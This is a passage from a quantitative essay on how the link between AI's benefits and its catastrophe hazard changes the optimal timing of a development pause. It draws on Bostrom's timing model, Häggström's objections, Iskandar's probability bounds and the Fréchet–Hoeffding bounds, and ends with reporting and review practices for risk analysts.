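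A rough calculation strongly favours the pause. Most of the five-year services come after the first two years, so with a 75% risk, a company at full speed would deliver at most about 31% of their value on average. The slower policy would deliver 0.92 × 0.87, or 80%. This assumes that services are equally valuable in every world. If AI brought larger benefits where the danger was greater, the case for the slower policy would be even stronger.

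Gan's results do change under a different link, in which stronger models make safety research more productive. A later pause may then be better. When productivity triples over the period and half of early knowledge goes out of date, the best time to begin a 12-month pause moves from the start to about month 9. A pause beginning then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for an immediate pause. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that reserves computing power for customers and safety would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 points because of the added state risk.

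### Bostrom's case for a short pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a conclusion less favourable to waiting. He asks when to launch superintelligence if the aim is to maximise the life expectancy of people alive today. He assumes they have 40 years left on average without it, and 1,400 if the launch succeeds and ends ageing. Launching immediately then raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that everyone dies is below 97%. If success added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33%.

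Waiting allows safety to improve but leaves people dying in the meantime. Let m₀ be today's mortality rate (1/40), p₀ the chance of catastrophe if the launch happens now and r the rate at which that chance declines. Expected remaining life with a launch after t years is

(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) × L.

The first term is life before the launch, and the second is life after it. The best waiting time, if it is positive, is

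t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − 1/L)].

If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, Bostrom calculates that the best wait is about eight months for an initial risk of 20% and 9.4 years for one of 50%. The best wait is longest when safety progress is fairly slow but not negligible.

Bostrom sets p₀ and L separately, so the results don't cover the case where the AI that extends lives the most is also the most dangerous. When both are uncertain, the formula can handle this case if L is replaced by its average and p₀ by the average risk weighted by the years of life at stake. This is the same kind of adjustment as the welfare-weighted hazard δ* earlier.

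Suppose life expectancy after a successful launch is equally likely to be 60 or 1,400 years, the initial risk is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, and safety work removes 10% of the risk each year.

| Dependence between risk and life extension | Weighted risk | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect negative | 12% | Launch at once |
| Independent | 30% | 4.8 years |
| Perfect positive | 48% | 9.3 years |

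The link therefore changes Bostrom's answer substantially, even with both marginal distributions fixed. The effect is larger than in Case B because life after a launch varies so widely. As with safety pauses in Case B, positive dependence makes a longer pause worthwhile.

Bostrom prefers a late pause, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He assumes that safety improves very fast for some weeks or months after the technology becomes available and more slowly afterwards, because researchers can learn most about a dangerous system once they have it to study. In many of the scenarios, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years.

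A further version adds safety tests, and the developer launches early if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing. The true risk starts at one of seven levels, from 1% to 99%, but the benefits of success are the same at every level. If the benefits rose with the risk, a failed test would also suggest larger benefits from success, which would weaken the case for giving up on the system and strengthen the case for fixing it.

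Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to less careful countries or companies. Computing power might build up and make progress dangerously fast once the pause ends. A temporary ban might also become permanent, and in Case B this does the most harm under negative dependence.

### Objections to counting only people alive today

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls the argument reckless, mainly because it gives no weight to future generations. Häggström adds that it replaces what people want with a calculation of their life expectancy, since most people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. The argument also leaves out consent, and Häggström thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence.

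Bostrom says openly that he considers only existing people and leaves the other perspective for later work. The paper concludes that its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with a warning that an overall judgment would have to include other important factors. Häggström finds this too convenient, because it lets Bostrom publish an argument for haste while disclaiming its conclusion. In Bostrom's defence, governments rarely give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, so counting everyone alive today equally is more generous than most policy. That makes the question worth studying, but it doesn't justify ignoring future people when answering it.

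Including them changes the answer far more than the link does. In the example above, suppose that humanity's survival is worth an additional 10,000 years of life for each person alive today, whether or not AI extends lives. The best wait under independence then rises from 4.8 years to nearly 37. It stays between 36 and 37 years from perfect negative to perfect positive dependence, because most of what a catastrophe would destroy is now the same in every world.

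The 10,000-year figure is arbitrary, and the calculation ignores other threats to humanity during the wait. If AI could also make the distant future much better, the value at stake would again vary between worlds, and the link could regain its importance.

The objections about preferences and consent are harder to put into the formula. Bostrom tries a version in which extra years of life matter less the more of them a person already has, but this lengthens most waits only modestly. With 10% safety progress a year, a 50% initial risk, a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after the launch, the best wait rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years. But someone who refuses to gamble with everyone's life at almost any odds has a different kind of preference, not just a slightly more cautious one, and no correlation between benefit and hazard would settle that disagreement.

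## What to report when the link is unknown

Many analysts will have distributions for AI's growth benefit and its hazard, but no data on the link between them, only conflicting arguments. They usually draw the two independently, and there is a reasonable case for doing so.

### The case for independence

Assuming that growth benefit and catastrophe hazard are independent is easy to explain and reproduce. Current data can't justify a specific correlation such as 0.4, and readers may take the number to mean that more is known about the link than actually is. People also disagree about whether the correlation is positive or negative.

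Zero correlation can be exactly the right assumption for a planner who maximises expected welfare. Expected welfare falls linearly as the covariance rises, so a planner who gives even odds to correlations of 0.5 and −0.5 gets the same answer as one who assumes zero.

The link may also have too little effect to be worth modelling. In the earlier example with economists' growth forecasts, it lowered expected welfare only from 356.8 to 356.5. Smith, Ryan and Evans suggested in 1992 that analysts could safely ignore small correlations when estimating the means of simple functions. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) objects that others have applied this advice too broadly, mainly because risk analysts usually care about extreme outcomes rather than means. That objection is weaker here because expected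 welfare is a mean.

Ferson and colleagues also describe situations in which dependence makes no difference. Suppose an analyst thinks the hazard is somewhere between zero and 30% but won't assign it a distribution. With the values of U from Case B, expected welfare could be anywhere from 274.0 to 391.5, and no assumption about the link would narrow that range.

### Independence as an assumption

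Iskandar (2026) argues in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* that independence is "a substantive modeling assumption" that analysts should defend like any other. Iskandar's earlier method for health economics, presented in *Probability Bound Analysis* (2021), assumed that all uncertain inputs were independent.

Disagreement about the sign doesn't by itself justify setting the correlation to zero. The even-odds argument works only for someone who has weighed the arguments for each sign and found that they balance. Even a small change in total welfare can also matter when comparing two options. In Case B, a correlation of 0.2 lowers expected welfare by 2.0, which is only 0.6% of the total but a quarter of AI's advantage over doing without it.

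Iskandar's new method handles uncertainty about both the distributions and the link:

1. For each poorly known input, the analyst draws two curves that enclose every distribution consistent with the known facts, such as a minimum, a median and a maximum.
2. The analyst cuts each input's probability scale into slices, combines the slices into cells, and finds the lowest and highest output in each cell.
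3. Each cell then needs a probability. Independence or a copula supplies one directly. If the link is unknown, a linear program searches every assignment that keeps each slice's total fixed, and finds the lowest and highest chance that the output falls below a given value.

Iskandar applies this method to a decision about how many animals to test before accepting an imported herd. The infection risk and the cost of an outbreak are poorly known, while the test's sensitivity and specificity have precise distributions. Dividing each of these four inputs into 20 slices gives 160,000 cells. The next table gives the width of the interval for the median loss and the highest possible chance of a loss above 3 million. "Unknown" means the method allows any link.

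| Scenario | Infection risk and outbreak cost | Sensitivity and specificity | Between the two pairs | Width, millions | Highest chance of large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent | Independent | Independent | 2.60 | 47.7% |
| 2 | Gaussian | Independent | Independent | 2.55 | 46.4% |
| 3 | Unknown | Independent | Independent | 2.72 | 50.2% |
| 4 | Independent | Gaussian | Independent | 2.60 | 47.5% |
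| 5 | Independent | Unknown | Independent | 2.63 | 47.5% |
| 6 | Gaussian | Gaussian | Independent | 2.58 | 46.3% |
| 7 | Gaussian | Unknown | Independent | 2.58 | 46.2% |
| 8 | Unknown | Gaussian | Independent | 2.72 | 50.0% |
| 9 | Unknown | Unknown | Independent | 2.66 | 50.0% |
| 10 | Independent | Gaussian | Unknown | 2.77 | 52.5% |
| 11 | Gaussian | Gaussian | Gaussian | 2.60 | 47.7% |

Iskandar concludes that dependence materially affects the bounds, but the effect looks fairly modest. Scenarios 4 and 10 differ only in the link between the two pairs, and leaving that link open widens the interval by 6% and raises the highest possible chance of a large loss by five percentage points. Most of the interval's width is present even under independence, because so little is known about infection risk and outbreak cost. Some of the smaller differences between scenarios are probably numerical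 error. Scenario 9 has weaker assumptions than scenario 8, so its exact interval can't be narrower, but its published interval is narrower.

For AI, uncertainty about the separate distributions can matter as much as uncertainty about the link between them. In Case B, with independence, lowering the higher hazard from 30% to 25% raises expected welfare from 332.8 to 342.6, and raising it to 35% reduces expected welfare to 323.0. An error of five percentage points in that hazard changes expected welfare about as much as switching from independence to either extreme form of dependence.

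### The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds

With only two quantities, and known distributions for both, the bounds are much simpler. Let u be the chance that growth is below some threshold and v the chance that the hazard is below another. The chance that both are below their thresholds, C(u, v), must satisfy

max(u + v − 1, 0) ≤ C(u, v) ≤ min(u, v).

For example, suppose that 70% of draws have growth below 5% and 80% have a hazard below 10%. At least 50% of draws must then meet both conditions, because at most 30% + 20% can miss one or the other. At most 70% can meet both, because only 70% meet the growth condition. If growth and hazard are independent, 56% meet both. Limits of this kind apply at every pair of thresholds, for every joint distribution with the same marginals. Wassily Hoeffding described them in 1940 and Maurice Fréchet in 1951.

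Perfect positive dependence reaches the upper limit at every pair of thresholds, and perfect negative dependence reaches the lower limit. Puccetti and Wang (2015), in *Extremal Dependence Concepts*, review the proof that one of these extremes also gives the highest average, and the other the lowest, for any function whose cross-effect has the same sign everywhere. The function (1 − δ)U meets this condition.

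For Case B, expected welfare can be anywhere from 322.8 to 342.7, the limits calculated earlier. Mixing draws from the two extremes in different proportions gives every value in between, and no copula can produce a value outside this range from the same two distributions.

Knowing the sign of the link narrows the range considerably. If, for every pair of thresholds, growth benefit and hazard are at least as likely to both fall below them as they would be under independence, the range is 322.8 to 332.8. Ferson and colleagues found that knowing the sign did much less to narrow the bounds on a whole distribution, especially in its tails.

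### When the two extremes are not enough

The extremes can miss the true range if the cross-effect changes sign, as it does for the share of draws in which AI is worth the risk. The next example uses Jones's formula at γ = 1.01. Growth is equally likely to be 5%, 10% or 20%, and the hazard 10%, 30% or 50%. The cells show the hazard paired with each growth rate and whether it is acceptable.

| Growth | Highest acceptable hazard | Perfect positive dependence | Perfect negative dependence | Another pairing |
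|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 10%, yes | 50%, no | 30%, no |
| 10% | 35% | 30%, yes | 30%, yes | 50%, no |
| 20% | 54% | 50%, yes | 10%, yes | 10%, yes |
| Share acceptable | | 100% | 67% | 33% |

The share can range from 33% to 100%, but checking only the extremes would give a range of 67% to 100%. A linear program like Iskandar's finds the true range because it searches all the pairings.

Percentiles of welfare, such as the level that only the worst 5% of draws fall below, have the same problem. *Detecting and modeling worst-case dependence structures between random inputs* (Benoumechiara, Michel and colleagues, 2018) presents a method of searching for such cases in engineering. The search starts with all inputs independent, then tests different copulas and strengths of dependence on each pair. It keeps the link that lowers the chosen percentile most, adds others in the same way, and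 stops when no further link lowers the percentile.

Benoumechiara and colleagues found that perfect dependence was the worst case in a model of river flooding. In two other examples, the worst case came at a Kendall correlation of about 0.5, so testing only the extremes would have missed it. They also studied an industrial component with six uncertain inputs, where the link was unknown for 13 of the 15 pairs. The output was the component's resistance divided by the stress on it, with a safety limit of 1. When they treated the unknown pairs as independent, the first percentile of this ratio was about 1.8. Their search for the worst case lowered it to about 1.1 by linking only four more pairs.

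The search may still miss the worst case, because it adds one pair at a time and tries only a few copula families. In a test with ten inputs, a simpler search with a fixed structure found nothing worse than independence, but the pair-by-pair search found a worse case. An analyst should therefore call the result "the worst case found".

*Joint Exclusivity* (2026) explains that the negative extreme may not exist with more than two linked inputs. The lower Fréchet–Hoeffding bound still holds for three quantities, but Puccetti and Wang note that there may be no joint distribution that reaches it.

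Combining growth and mortality into U, as before, avoids this problem for expected welfare, but the link between growth and mortality still needs a separate check. If fast growth and longer lives never occurred together in Case B, the range would become 324.2 to 338.6.

### A procedure for reporting

Ferson and colleagues recommend starting with no assumption about dependence and narrowing the range as evidence comes in, instead of starting from independence. That is sensible, but readers also need the independent result, because it is the one they can compare with other studies. For an adoption decision, the following steps cover both:

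1. Before running the simulation, write down which correlations between U and δ seem plausible, and why.
2. Report expected welfare with independent draws.
3. Sort the draws to find expected welfare under perfect positive and perfect negative dependence. If both lead to the same decision, say so and stop.
4. Otherwise, report the break-even correlation and judge whether plausible correlations reach it.

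Sorting comes first because the break-even correlation may be impossible to reach when the distributions are lopsided. In the earlier example with a 10% chance of a 60% hazard, sorting gives a range of 329.5 to 336.1, so the planner adopts AI whatever the link between growth and hazard.

In Case B, the extremes lead to different conclusions, so step 4 is necessary. A correlation of 0.78 is hard to judge directly, but here it means that someone who learned that AI would bring fast growth and longer lives would raise their estimate of the hazard from 15% to about 27%. If they learned that AI would bring neither, they would lower the estimate to about 3%.

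That is a strong link, but not an absurd one. The earlier scenario examples based on economists' forecasts gave correlations between growth and hazard of about 0.3 or less, whereas Growiec and Prettner's decision tree gave 0.99 because both explosive growth and extinction require an AI takeover. None of these figures covers lifespan, which matters more than growth in Case B. Suppose the analyst settles on −0.2 to 0.5 as the plausible range. The full statement could read:

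> With hazard and survival welfare drawn independently, expected welfare is 332.8 with AI and 325.0 without it, which favours adoption. The true link between them is unknown, and expected welfare with AI could be anywhere from 322.8 (perfect positive dependence) to 342.7 (perfect negative dependence). A linear correlation above 0.78 would reverse the decision. Correlations from −0.2 to 0.5 seemed plausible before the simulation was run, and they give an expected welfare of 334.8 to 327.8. The analysis therefore favours adoption, with moderate confidence. The main reason for doubt is that a single cause, such as whether AI takes over, might determine both the benefits and the danger, which could push the correlation above 0.78. These results take the two separate distributions as given. Even under independence, raising the higher hazard from 30% to 35% would reverse the decision.

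For planners who won't accept a judgment about which correlations are plausible, Iskandar lists decision rules that use only the bounds. Under interval dominance, one option wins only if its worst expected result beats the other's best, and in Case B neither does. Maximin picks the option with the best worst case, so it rejects AI, whose worst expected result is 322.8, against 325.0 without it. That is very cautious, since it gives up a possible gain of 17.7 to avoid a possible loss of 2.2. A planner who instead minimised the largest possible regret would adopt AI.

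### Errors a reviewer can detect

The easiest error to find is an unstated joint distribution. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observes that work on catastrophic AI risk usually handles uncertainty through narrative or multiple scenarios instead of explicit probabilities. Even simulations with explicit probabilities may list a range for every input without specifying how the inputs vary together. The US Environmental Protection Agency set a higher standard in its 1997 *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis*, where it told analysts to discuss whether moderate or strong correlations are present and how they affect the output.

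If the link is undocumented, a reviewer can calculate the rank correlation between hazard and survival welfare in the draws. With 10,000 draws, a value within about 0.02 of zero suggests that the code drew them independently. Reporting a correlation without naming the copula is a milder form of the same error, because the software has to use some copula anyway. The number of draws with both quantities in their top 5% gives some indication of which kind it used.

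Choosing each correlation separately can produce an impossible correlation matrix. Suppose the documentation lists correlations of 0.8 between growth and lifespan, 0.7 between growth and hazard, and −0.3 between lifespan and hazard. Each looks reasonable, but the first two require the third to be at least 0.13. The matrix therefore has a negative eigenvalue, which means that some weighted sum of the three quantities would have a negative variance. Some programs stop with an error message, while others adjust the matrix, so the correlations in the draws no longer match those in the documentation. Ferson and colleagues report that early versions of the risk-analysis program @Risk didn't check for impossible matrices and would have produced nonsense.

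A single linear correlation can also be impossible to achieve if the distributions are skewed. The draws are then less correlated than the documentation states.

The easiest way to catch growth forecasts that already include extinction is to check the wording of the original question. A request for "expected growth" without "if no catastrophe happens" is a warning sign. Such forecasts also tend to fall as hazards rise, so the reviewer can divide each one by 1 − δ and see whether the pattern disappears. This test is only suggestive, because some forecasters may really believe that safer AI would bring faster growth.

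It is harder to prove that an analyst chose the correlation after seeing the result. The typical sign is a single, oddly specific value just past the break-even point, reported without an explanation or results for nearby values. In Case B, expected welfare is 325.8 at a correlation of 0.7, which favors accepting AI, but falls to 324.8 at 0.8, which favors rejecting it. An analyst who reports only 0.8 may have an honest reason, such as an expert's estimate. The reviewer should ask for a dated record of that estimate and for the results at other correlations. If the project's version history shows that the correlation changed after the first full run, the analyst should explain why and publish both results.
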